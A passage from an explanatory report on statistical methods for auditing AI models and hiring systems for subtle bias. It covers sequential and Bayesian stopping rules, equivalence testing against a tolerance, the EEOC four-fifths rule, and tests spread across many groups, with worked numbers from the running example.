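Suppose the audit stops at the second look with 867 picks for A, or 54.2%. The statistical methods for correcting this figure give very different results.

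John Whitehead's bias-adjusted estimate is the true rate for which the design's average result, across all the ways the audit could end, equals the observed rate. Audits of a model with a true rate of 54.0% would average about 54.2%, so the adjusted estimate is 54.0%. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021), Chang and colleagues applied this idea to group sequential designs with yes-or-no data. A median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, stays at about 54.2% because few audits stop at the first look.

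A conditional estimate is based only on audits that stop at the second look. As the table shows, a model with a true rate of 52% averages 54.2% in those audits, so the conditional estimate is 52.0%. This removes the exaggeration but makes the estimate unstable. With 860 picks instead of 867, the estimate would fall below 50% and contradict the finding that the model favours A.

An auditor who chose among these methods after seeing the count could report anything from 52.0% to 54.2%. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the method in the analysis plan, and they prefer unbiased or bias-reduced estimates where these exist. Drug regulators are moving in the same direction. Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials*, report that a trial's main estimate is generally expected to have "limited to no bias". An audit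 report should also give the raw count and the look at which the audit stopped, so readers can apply a different correction.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance. If an audit stops at the first look with 460 picks, the ordinary interval runs from 54.1% to 60.9% and misses the true rate of 52%. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every query, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. The auditor can therefore stop at any time and report the latest interval.

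In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct such intervals from bets. For every candidate rate, the auditor starts a separate game with $1 and bets that the candidate is wrong. The interval contains the candidates whose games have left her with less than $20. By Ville's inequality, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 in the game against the true rate.

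The forced choice has a simple version with an explicit formula, which goes back to work by Herbert Robbins around 1970. After n queries, the interval extends this far on each side of the measured rate:

√[ (n + r) × ln((n + r)/(rα²)) ] / (2n)

The constant r determines the number of queries at which the sequence is most efficient compared with an ordinary interval. The table uses α = 0.05 and r = 460, which suits an audit of about 3,862 queries.

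| Queries | Ordinary 95% interval, points | Confidence sequence, points |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | ±3.5 | ±5.9 |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 | ±3.9 |
| 3,862 | ±1.6 | ±2.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.5 |

At 3,862 queries, the confidence sequence is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval, and an auditor needs about 2.4 times as many queries to get the same width. If the measured rate is exactly 52%, the ordinary interval excludes 50% but the confidence sequence does not. The extra width allows for the exaggeration in the estimate, although the sequence is still centred on that uncorrected estimate. After 460 picks in 800 queries, it runs from 51.6% to 63.4%, a range that includes the true rate.

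Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences to measure a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions. Results from earlier models predict which questions the new one will get right, and these predictions help choose the next question. Poor predictions make the confidence interval narrow more slowly but do not invalidate it. The evaluation stops once the interval's full width is below a target between 5 and 15 points.

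In the paper's simulations, choosing questions uniformly at random was often about as good as using more elaborate rules, and no rule was best in every setting. One reason is that when a rule rarely picks certain questions, the auditor has to make small bets, which slows the elimination of wrong candidates. The paper is a preliminary version. Its simple algorithm does not strictly have the 95% guarantee because it checks only a few hundred candidate rates. An auditor who puts the same prompts to every new model could use earlier results in this way, but the targets tested are too wide for a bias of 2 points.

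### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Suppose two auditors each send 1,000 queries and get 520 picks for A. One planned to send exactly 1,000, while the other checked after every query and stopped when she liked the result. The p-value of 0.11 is valid only for the first auditor. Many Bayesian statisticians say the two should still draw the same conclusion.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of bias before the audit (the prior odds) by the Bayes factor to get the odds afterwards (the posterior odds). The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, averaged over the possible rates if a hypothesis allows more than one. For 52% against 50%, it is 2.23 for both auditors, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become a 69% probability of bias. The second auditor's stopping rule depends only on the answers, so given those answers she was certain to stop under either hypothesis, and the probability of stopping cancels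 out of the ratio.

This is an application of the likelihood principle, which holds that the data affect the conclusion only through their probability under each hypothesis. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace the argument about stopping rules to George Barnard in the 1940s. They quote Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), who allow researchers to keep collecting data until they run out of "time, money, or patience".

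The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported this view in 2014 with simulations. He generated data from both hypotheses equally often and stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended with the same posterior odds, the two hypotheses had generated the data in a ratio close to those odds, so early stopping had not made the odds misleading.

The critics accept the calculation but point out that the false positive rate still depends on the stopping rule. Suppose an auditor reports bias when the Bayes factor for 52% against 50% reaches 3. She would wrongly report bias in about 4.6% of neutral models if she checked once, after 3,862 queries, but in about a third of them if she checked after every query without a limit. *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* examines such effects while agreeing that the Bayesian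 interpretation of the evidence does not depend on the stopping rule.

The Bayesians are right that a low false positive rate does not make most accusations correct. Suppose 1% of models pick A 52% of the time and the rest are neutral. The auditor accuses a model if its Bayes factor reaches 20 and otherwise keeps querying it until she gives up. Out of 10,000 models, she accuses at most 100 biased ones and nearly 500 neutral ones. Her false positive rate is below 5%, yet about five accusations in six are false. The posterior odds account for the rarity of bias, but to compute them the auditor has to know how rare it is.

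### What happens when the prior is wrong

Rouder's result holds on average over the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that this is a serious limitation because most researchers use default priors that do not represent their beliefs.

De Heide and Grünwald's example for coin tosses is Jeffreys' prior, which makes a rate within 1 point of 0% or 100% about ten times as probable as a rate between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is in the first range and loses $1 if it is in the second. When they asked several Bayesians who use the prior for testing, most said they would not take the bet.

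The running example shows how such a prior can mislead an auditor. Suppose she assumes that a biased model is equally likely to pick A at any rate from 0 to 100%, and she stops after 100 queries with 66 picks for A. Her Bayes factor is about 22 in favour of bias. But if biased models actually pick A 52% of the time, these answers are only 3.3 times as probable from a biased model as from a neutral one. Her prior gave too much weight to large biases, and she stopped when the data looked most like a large bias.

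de Heide and Grünwald found the same pattern when they repeated Rouder's simulations with a fixed effect instead of drawing a new one from the prior each time. With a fixed sample size, the stated odds were only slightly off. With optional stopping, the odds at an early stop were considerably too high on average.

The prior also determines whether a Bayesian analysis corrects the exaggerated estimate. After 867 picks in 1,600 queries, an auditor with a flat prior reports the uncorrected 54.2%. If her prior for the excess is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, she reports 53.0%. The correction is reasonable if she based that prior on many earlier audits, but the company can dispute it if the prior is only a guess.

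### When a Bayes factor is also an e-process

A misleading Bayes factor can still limit false accusations. If the null hypothesis specifies a single probability for every possible sequence of answers, the expected Bayes factor under it is:

sum over all sequences of P₀ × (P₁/P₀) = sum of P₁ = 1

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of a sequence under the null hypothesis and the alternative. The same holds at any stopping time, so the Bayes factor is an e-process, and if the model is neutral, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can use any prior for the size of the bias, as long as she fixes it in advance and it does not depend on the stopping rule. She can therefore report bias at the 5% level based on the Bayes factor of 22 above, even though 22 to 1 is a poor estimate of the odds.

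The forced choice meets this condition because a neutral model picks A exactly half the time, but an audit of two groups with an unknown acceptance rate does not. The auditor then needs a prior for that rate too, and Hendriksen and colleagues show that the 5% limit on the false positive rate holds only on average over this prior. A system whose acceptance rate is unlikely under the prior may face a higher risk of false accusation. This problem does not arise in some special cases, such as a test of a mean with unknown variance, if the auditor uses a particular prior and a suitable stopping rule. For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can avoid it by using matched pairs, as in Wald's test.

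Hendriksen and colleagues distinguish exploratory research from high-stakes decisions. An auditor deciding which of several models to examine further can use posterior odds, since a mistake wastes only some queries. An auditor accusing a company of bias needs a guarantee that does not rely on the auditor's prior, because the company has no reason to accept that prior. The auditor can also report the posterior odds for a stated range of priors, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on how common they think such bias is.

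Bayes factors can also favour the null hypothesis. In *Detecting implicit biases of large language models with Bayesian hypothesis testing*, Si, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared them with an exact binomial test on three language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, using two-option questions about social stereotypes. They argue that Bayes factors are robust to small samples and, unlike the binomial test, can distinguish evidence of no bias from a lack of evidence for bias.

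The second claim needs care when the bias is subtle. If a model picks A 50 times in 100 queries, the Bayes factor favours neutrality by 8 to 1 over an alternative in which all rates are equally likely, but by only 1.08 to 1 over a rate of 52%. The small sample is good evidence against a large bias but provides almost no evidence about a bias of 2 percentage points.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

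An auditor can also stop when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it contains 50%. Near an even split, this hardly biases the estimate, because the width depends almost entirely on the number of queries. An ordinary 95% interval of ±1 point takes 9,604 queries at a measured rate of 50% and about 9,590 at 52%. So the audit stops at nearly the same point whichever company the model favours, and it behaves like an audit of fixed size.

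The interval's width depends much more on the answers when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model rarely succeeds at a task, a run of early failures narrows the interval before the first success appears. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) addresses this in optstop, a UK AI Security Institute program for deciding when to end a model evaluation. If the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target.

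By default, optstop stops testing a model on a task once a 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide. According to the posterior, the true value has a 97% probability of being inside that interval. The program can also stop repeating individual questions whose results are already clear, and it has a fallback rule for intervals that have almost stopped narrowing.

Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, usually ten repetitions of 200 questions. All the trials ran, and the program recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

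The setting closest to the running example is a science test on which GPT-4o got about half the questions right. The program would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 trials. At that point, scores on the same questions were on average 1.1 points higher than in the full run, with an interval from 0.7 points lower to 2.9 points higher. This error is small for a general measure of ability, but it is more than half the size of the bias in the running example.

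An interval of the default width cannot reliably reveal that bias, because 52% ± 2.5 points includes 50%. With independent answers, reaching this width takes about 1,880 queries, and the interval then excludes 50% in only about a third of audits of the biased model. For a power of 0.80, the auditor would have to narrow the full width from 5 points to about 2.9, which takes roughly 5,670 queries. The GPT-4o test needed only 815 trials because its interval described the model's average performance on those particular questions, and repeated answers to the same question tend to agree.

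An auditor should also check the coverage of the intervals before using them to accuse anyone of bias. In Pilditch's simulations with moderate differences between questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. If an audit of a neutral model had the same coverage, the interval would wrongly exclude 50% in about 20% of cases instead of 6%. Pilditch stresses that optstop guarantees an interval's width rather than its coverage. He justifies early stopping by the principle that the stopping rule does not affect the posterior, but acknowledges that this does not strictly apply to individual questions, where the program adjusts the prior to the data.

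## How can an audit conclude that the bias is within a tolerance?

Every test so far is designed to prove that a model is biased. Failing to find bias does not show that the model is unbiased, because a small audit misses most subtle biases. A provider that wants to pass therefore has an incentive to prefer a small audit.

To show that a system's bias is within a tolerance, the auditor has to reverse the burden of proof. Her null hypothesis is that the bias is at least as large as the tolerance, and she tries to reject it. This is called equivalence testing, and drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic medicine is absorbed like the original.

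### Two claims and the space between them

Suppose a regulator allows 1 point of favouritism, so the model in the running example may pick company A up to 51% of the time. The auditor can try to prove either of two claims:

- The model exceeds the tolerance. The null hypothesis is a rate of 51% or less, and the measured rate must be far enough above 51%.
- The model is within the tolerance. The null hypothesis is a rate of 51% or more, and the measured rate must be far enough below 51%.

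With 20,000 queries and a 5% error rate for each claim, the observed rate must be about 0.6 points from the tolerance limit to support either claim. The auditor reports a violation if the model picks A at least 10,317 times, compliance if it picks A at most 10,083 times, and an inconclusive result otherwise.

| True rate of picking A | Reports compliance | Reports a violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
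| 50% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 50.5% | 41% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 51% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 51.5% | 0.1% | 41% | 59% |
| 52% | 0% | 88% | 12% |

An audit with fewer than about 6,760 queries cannot show that a model complies, even if the model picks A in exactly half of them, because 50% is then less than 1.645 standard errors below 51%.

The test above only checks for favouritism towards A, so a model that picks A just 40% of the time would also pass. If favouritism towards B matters too, the auditor must also show that the rate is above 49%. Donald Schuirmann described this pair of one-sided tests in 1987. Each test can use the full 5% significance level, because the model passes only if both succeed. However, the audit then needs about 21,400 queries for a neutral model to pass with a probability of 0.80, compared with 15,450 when testing one direction. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly compared their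 interval for the hiring penalty with a margin they had set.

An audit can show both that a model is biased and that the bias is within the tolerance. For example, if an unbiased model would pick A 50% of the time, the tolerance allows up to 51%, and the model picks A 50,600 times in 100,000 queries, then its rate is 3.8 standard errors above 50% and 2.5 below 51%.

### The cost of a tolerance

With a tolerance of 1 point, the distance the test has to detect shrinks from 2 points to 1, so the number of queries needed roughly quadruples in every design.

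| Design | Telling 52% from 50% | Telling 52% from 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 3,862 | 15,444 |
| Wald's test, average | 2,382 | 9,530 |
| Betting, average | 3,744 | 14,970 |

The auditor can use the same betting test with different odds. Each pick of A multiplies her wealth by 0.52/0.51, and each pick of B multiplies it by 0.48/0.49. The game is then fair if the model picks A 51% of the time, and she loses on average if the rate is lower. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5% for any compliant model, not just a neutral one. To prove compliance, she bets the other way, with factors of 0.50/0.51 for A and 0.50/0.49 for B. Clearing a neutral model this way also takes about 15,000 queries on average.

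The audit would cost about $240 at 1.6 cents per query, but $90,000 for agentic runs at $6 each. A regulator that sets a tolerance close to the biases it worries about may therefore be requiring an audit that is too expensive to run.

### The generalised likelihood ratio

Wald's test needs one specific rate for each hypothesis, but a tolerance gives a whole range on each side. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) deals with this by letting the data choose the best representative of each side. Pitsiorlas and colleagues built their audit on it. After each query, the auditor:

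1. finds the pair of acceptance rates that makes the answers so far most probable, among all pairs whose gap exceeds the tolerance;
2. does the same among all pairs whose gap is within the tolerance;
3. takes the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, written Λ;
4. reports a violation if Λ is at least 2.77, reports compliance if it is at most −1.56, and otherwise sends another query.

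One of the two searches is trivial, because the measured rates always fit the data best on their own side of the tolerance. On the other side, the two best-fitting rates differ by exactly the tolerance, so the auditor has to search for only one number.

For example, if a system accepts 360 of 600 men (60%) and 288 of 600 women (48%) and the tolerance is 5 points, the violating rates that best fit the answers are 60% and 48%, and the best-fitting compliant rates are 56.5% and 51.5%. The answers are about 20 times as probable under the first pair, so Λ is 2.98 and the auditor reports a violation. If the system had accepted 54% of both groups, Λ would be −1.51, not quite low enough for the auditor to report compliance.

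In large samples, Λ is close to Z²/2 if the measured gap exceeds the tolerance and −Z²/2 if it is within the tolerance, where Z is the distance between the two in standard errors. The boundaries are therefore about 2.35 standard errors for a violation and 1.77 for compliance. Clearing a system takes weaker evidence than finding a violation because the boundaries come from Wald's formula with error rates of 5% for a false finding of violation and 20% for a false certificate. A regulator who considers the two errors equally serious should choose the same rate for both.

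### Why Wald's guarantee no longer holds

Wald's boundaries control error rates because both hypotheses are fixed before the first answer. The GLR fits its hypotheses to the answers, so the best-fitting hypothesis in which the bias exceeds the tolerance reflects chance patterns as well as real ones. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore describe the boundaries as operational thresholds and do not claim exact error rates for them.

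The problem is worst at the start. Suppose the first five cases are three men, all accepted, and two women, both rejected. The best violating explanation is that the system accepts all men and no women, which makes these answers certain. The best compliant explanation is that it accepts 63% of men and 58% of women, which gives these answers a probability of 4.4%. Λ is then 3.12, and the audit ends with a finding of violation after five queries. If a perfectly fair system accepts half of all applicants and the two groups are equally common, a split this lopsided in one direction or the other ends 3.9% of audits at the fifth query. That is already most of the 5% allowed for false positives, and later queries add many more chances of one. An auditor who uses the GLR should at least wait for a reasonable number of cases from each group before first checking Λ, and should simulate the false positive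 rate of the whole procedure.

No choice of boundaries lets a test reliably distinguish a gap just above the tolerance from one just below it. A system with a gap of 5.01 points produces practically the same answers as one with a gap of 4.99, so a test that flags the 4.99-point system in at most 5% of audits will flag the 5.01-point system only slightly more often. Wald avoided this problem by leaving a space between his hypotheses and guaranteeing no error rates for values inside it.

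The auditor can restore control of the false positive rate by never testing a hypothesis on an answer she used to choose it. In one corrected version of the GLR, she computes the probability of each answer using rates estimated only from earlier answers, multiplies these probabilities together, and divides the product by the probability of all the answers under the compliant rates that fit them best. The result exceeds 20 in at most 5% of audits of any compliant system, however long they run.

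Chugg and colleagues achieve the same with bets. The auditor plays two games, starting with 50 cents in each, and subtracts the tolerance ε from the difference between the two groups' outputs. Each step multiplies her wealth in the two games by:

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀ − ε)

The first game makes money if the system favours group 0 by more than the tolerance, and the second if it favours group 1 by more than the tolerance. The auditor reports a violation when either game reaches $20. If the system complies, each game has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching $20, so the chance of a false report is at most 5%.

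The paper's description mistakenly lets the stake λ become negative, as in the test without a tolerance. A negative stake in the first game is a bet that the gap is smaller than ε. If the system were perfectly fair, the auditor would keep winning that bet until she accused the system of a violation. The guarantee holds only if she keeps both stakes at zero or above.

If the acceptance rates are 52% and 50% and 5.8% of matched pairs disagree, this test takes about 4,200 pairs on average with a tolerance of 1 point and the best stake, compared with 850 pairs without a tolerance. Most of the increase comes from the shorter distance to detect, because the 2-point difference is only 1 point above the tolerance. The rest comes from dividing the money between two games.

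### A trial on census data

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the GLR on small neural networks that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used two datasets, one covering California in 2018 and the other an older standard benchmark called Adult. The protected attribute was sex, the tolerance was 5 points, and the budget was 4,000 queries. They drew cases in random order from a pool of records held out from training, and repeated each audit 20 times.

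They audited two models on each dataset, one trained carefully and one trained briefly, by two measures. The first is the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income. The second is the gap in true positive rates, meaning how often it predicts a high income for people who have one. They took the gap in the full pool as the correct answer in each case.

The verdicts in the last column come from audits that saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions. The middle columns give the average number of queries for these audits and for two others with more access, one to the model's scores and the other to its logits.

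| Dataset and measure | True gap, points | Queries, decisions | Queries, scores | Queries, logits | Verdicts from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, predictions | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 | 100% violation |
| Adult, predictions | 17.1 | 215 | 114 | 75 | 100% violation |
| California, predictions | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 75% violation, 25% inconclusive |
| California, predictions | 8.9 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 | 70% violation, 30% inconclusive |
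| Adult, true positives | 8.2 | 2,492 | 3,045 | 2,717 | 30% violation, 70% inconclusive |
| Adult, true positives | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 | 20% violation, 80% inconclusive |
| California, true positives | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 | 70% compliance, 30% inconclusive |
| California, true positives | 0.9 | 1,257 | 550 | 2,829 | 90% compliance, 10% violation |

The distance between the gap and the tolerance explains most of the pattern. A gap of 17 points is 12 points above the tolerance and a gap of 9 points is 4 above it, so the smaller gap should take roughly nine times as many queries. The measured ratio is about twelve. The percentages are rough because each row has 20 runs, and 15 verdicts out of 20 are compatible with a true frequency from 51% to 91%.

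The only errors were in the last row, where two audits flagged a model as biased although its gap was less than 1 point. Two false positives in 20 audits could happen by chance if the false positive rate is 5%, but they would also be expected from a test that can be misled by its first few cases.

For gaps of about 8 points, the average query counts hide how early some audits stopped, because they include audits that ran out of cases. The Adult pool contained 3,362 people with high incomes, and every inconclusive audit queried all of them, so the four audits that found a violation at the 7.5-point gap did so after only about 310 queries on average. If half of the high earners were women and the model recognised 60% of all high earners, the measured gap at that point must have been around 18 points, more than twice the true one. These audits therefore reached the correct verdict because chance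 had exaggerated the gap in their samples. Under the same assumptions, a fixed test would need about 9,300 cases to detect a 7.5-point gap against this tolerance with a power of 0.80.

### The comparison with a fixed sample

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared the sequential audits with a benchmark that always used the full query budget. The benchmark was right in 95% to 100% of runs, while the sequential audits were right in 20% to 100%, counting an inconclusive result as wrong. Pitsiorlas and colleagues conclude that sequential testing uses fewer queries but is less accurate.

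For the true positive rates on Adult, the comparison is meaningless. The benchmark used all 3,362 cases, and those same cases defined the right answer, so it could not be wrong. The GLR also reached the end of the pool in most of these audits, but without reaching a decision, because its formula treats the cases as a sample from an unlimited population. Counting is enough to establish how the model treated these 3,362 people, which is what the benchmark measures, but the pool has too little data to establish how the model will treat future applicants, which is what the GLR tests.

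The sequential audit used about 200 queries instead of 4,000 on the 17-point gaps. But a fixed test planned for a gap of that size would need only about 220 cases if the model predicted a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women. The sequential audit's advantage is that the auditor did not have to know the gap beforehand.

A certificate covers only the measure that the auditor tested. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained another model on the Adult data to predict high incomes equally often for men and women. The rates at which it predicted high incomes for the two groups differed by 0.4 points, well within the tolerance, but its true positive rates differed by 32.3 points.

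### Scores and logits

A score is the probability that the model assigns to a high income, and the logit is the unbounded number from which it calculates that probability. A decision shows only whether the score was above the cut-off, so a score of 0.51 looks the same as one of 0.99. With access to logits, the average number of queries for the 9.2-point gap fell from 2,349 to 708.

However, the two audits test different things. If a model scores every man 0.51 and every woman 0.49, with a cut-off of 0.50, the average scores differ by 2 points but the decisions differ by 100. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call the audits of scores and logits proxies. A tolerance of 5 points in decisions has no fixed equivalent in logits, so the auditor has to choose a separate tolerance, and a stricter one makes violations quicker to find and compliance slower to prove. The California results fit this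 pattern, since using logits cut the number of queries needed to find violations by two thirds, but the audits of the two compliant models mostly ended without a verdict.

This difficulty disappears when a model picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities, as language models normally do. In the running example, the average probability of picking A is the rate the auditor wants to know. If the provider reveals the probability for each prompt, and these probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 52%, the auditor needs only about 155 prompts, instead of 3,862, to distinguish the model from a neutral one.

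### Reporting an inconclusive result

An inconclusive audit can still rule out some rates. If the model picks A 10,250 times in 20,000 queries, the auditor cannot say whether the true rate is above 51%, but she can reject both 50% and 52%. The audit report should therefore include the interval of rates she cannot reject.

Whether the system can operate until the audit reaches a conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a violation, the provider keeps operating and benefits from a short audit. If the provider must prove compliance, an unfinished audit leaves it without a certificate, so it has a reason to grant more queries. It may also commission one audit after another until it passes, so failed attempts have to count too.

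### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal threshold of this kind comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The EEOC's guidelines on hiring procedures (1978) generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applies this rule to hiring software. In its example, 48 of 80 White applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) pass an automated personality test. The ratio of the two rates is 50%, well below the 80% threshold.

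The tolerance is a ratio, so its size in percentage points depends on the selection rate. If the highest group's selection rate is 50%, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, but if it is 10%, the rule allows only 2. The table shows how many cases per group a fixed-sample test needs to reach the correct verdict with a power of 0.80.

| Selection rates | Ratio | Correct verdict | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
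| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | Above four-fifths | 250 |
| 52% and 50% | 0.96 | Above four-fifths | 360 |
| 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Below four-fifths | 960 |
| 10% and 10% | 1.00 | Above four-fifths | 2,280 |
| 10% and 7% | 0.70 | Below four-fifths | 7,590 |

Detecting the gap between 52% and 50% takes about 7,700 cases per group, but showing that the two rates satisfy the four-fifths rule takes only 360. Most subtle bias easily passes this rule. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, for example, the ratio of the contact rates for Black and White applicants was 0.92, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

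The rule is unreliable in small samples when it is applied to raw counts without a statistical test. If a fair procedure selects half of all applicants and 20 people from each of two groups apply, the measured ratio falls below four-fifths 46% of the time. Under the guidelines, a difference that fails the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" in 2023 and warned that it might not accept compliance as sufficient, so an employer who proves a ratio above 0.80 has not proved that its software is lawful.

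The rule may soon be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), while noting that they were still in effect. It argued that they hold employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent and so push them towards decisions based on race. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC expects to issue the final rule in November 2026 and bring it into force in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which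 adds that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

Liability for disparate impact, meaning harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral, does not depend on the guidelines. Congress wrote this liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination, but it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence for that.

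## How should queries be divided when the bias may lie in any of many groups?

The tests so far examine one comparison that the auditor chose in advance. Often she suspects that a system treats somebody unfairly but doesn't know whom. Suppose the model in the running example serves customers in 20 countries. In one country it picks company A's offer 52% of the time, and in the other 19 it is neutral.

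Pooling the answers from all countries makes the bias hard to detect. If every country gets the same number of queries, the model picks A in 50.1% of them overall, and a fixed-size test needs about 1.5 million queries to detect an excess that small.

The auditor can instead play a separate betting game for each country, starting with $1 in each. If she reported bias whenever any game reached $20, the false positive rate could be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 games, which raises the threshold from $20 to $400. Because the logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20, the average number of queries in the biased country doubles from about 3,740 to about 7,490. She doesn't know which country that is, so she has to send that many to every country, about 150,000 in total. That costs $2,400 for short queries and $900,000 for agentic runs.

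The correction doubles the number of queries, and the search multiplies it by 20. With 400 countries, the threshold would be $8,000 and detecting the bias would take about 11,200 queries for the biased country, only 50% more, but the total across all countries would be 4.5 million. The auditor can therefore cut the total more by sending fewer queries to the neutral countries than by improving the correction.

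### Merging the evidence from all groups

The corrected test uses only the game with the most money, which wastes evidence if the model favours A in many countries. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares taking this maximum with averaging or multiplying the auditor's wealth across the games. It also proposes a "balanced" test, which adds half the average to half the product. The null hypothesis in all four tests is that no group has a bias.

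The table applies the four tests to the 20 countries, with a constant stake of 4% in every game. The figures are approximate averages.

| Test | Reports bias when | Total queries, one biased country | Total queries, 20 biased countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the richest game reaches $400 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Average | the average reaches $20 | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| Product | the product reaches 20 | rarely reports bias | 3,740 |
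| Balanced | half of each adds up to 20 | 167,000 | 4,600 |

With equal constant stakes, taking the product is the same as putting all the answers into a single game. If the model is biased in every country, the audit therefore needs no more queries than an audit of one country. If it is biased in only one, each of the 19 neutral games shrinks about as fast as the biased one grows, so the product falls towards zero. The product grows in the long run only if more than half of the countries have the bias. In each case, the balanced test needs slightly more queries than the better of the other tests, but the auditor doesn't have to guess how widespread the bias is.

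Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 groups with an alpha of 1%. When only a few groups were biased (the paper gives the share as both 1% and 5%), the maximum and the average were fastest, and the product had not reported bias after 1,000 steps. With 30% of groups biased, the wealth of all four tests typically crossed the threshold after 140 to 200 steps. With 75% biased, the product and the balanced test typically needed 50 steps or fewer, and the maximum and the average took longer.

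Each step takes one observation from every group, so 50 steps require 12,500 observations. The simulated biases were also easier to detect than the one in the running example, because each observation carried about 31 times as much evidence.

The researchers then tested ConceptCLIP, a model that diagnoses medical images, on ten kinds of image. For eight of them, its predictions were off by at least 5 percentage points on average, and the product and balanced tests detected these errors first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, the maximum and average tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

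The theory behind the product test is less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. When all the groups have a bias, only the part of the bound on detection time that depends on alpha shrinks in proportion to the number of groups, whereas the summary says the whole detection time does. A second part, which accounts for learning the stakes, doesn't shrink as groups are added. For 20 groups with a 2-point bias, this second part is the larger one unless alpha is below about 10⁻⁵⁶, ignoring constants. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and the product test does show a real advantage in the simulations.

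Unlike the maximum and the average, the product also requires the answers from different groups to be independent. Suppose the auditor sends the same pair of offers on behalf of all 20 countries in each round, and the model always gives all 20 the same answer. The product is then one game's wealth raised to the 20th power, and it passes 20 as soon as that game reaches $1.16. This would happen in about 85% of audits of a neutral model. An auditor who wants to use the product, or the balanced test that contains it, should write separate offers for each country.

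From the product or the average, an auditor can conclude only that the model is biased somewhere. The maximum also identifies the country, because a neutral country's game has at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching $400. An auditor who must name the customers a company treats unfairly needs this stricter test.

### Giving up on groups early

Merging makes better use of the answers, but every group still gets the same number of queries. Wald's test avoids most of these queries because it has a lower boundary at which the auditor stops testing a group. If she runs it separately in each country, with a false positive rate of 0.25% and a power of 0.80, a neutral country takes about 1,980 queries on average and the biased one about 5,370. The total is about 43,000 instead of 150,000, although this search misses the biased country 20% of the time.

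In *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments*, Avivi, Kline and colleagues (2021) study a more flexible version of this idea for employers. They simulate an auditor who decides after every reply whether to send another application and, if so, what kind. They fitted a statistical model to data from an earlier experiment that had sent four applications to each of 2,305 jobs for new graduates.

Two features of those data make adaptive choices worthwhile. By their estimates, about 53% of the jobs had less than a 1% chance of responding even to a White applicant, so the auditor learned nothing from most applications to them. There was no discrimination at about 79% of jobs, but at the rest, the odds of a callback were roughly 36 times higher for White applicants than for equivalent Black ones.

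The simulated auditor may send each job up to eight applications. In the researchers' main example, she proceeds as follows:

1. She begins with strong applications under White-sounding names, to find out whether the employer responds to anyone.
2. If the first three get no response, she gives up. This happens at 72% of jobs and by itself saves 45% of the maximum number of applications.
3. If the employer responds, she switches to strong applications under Black-sounding names.
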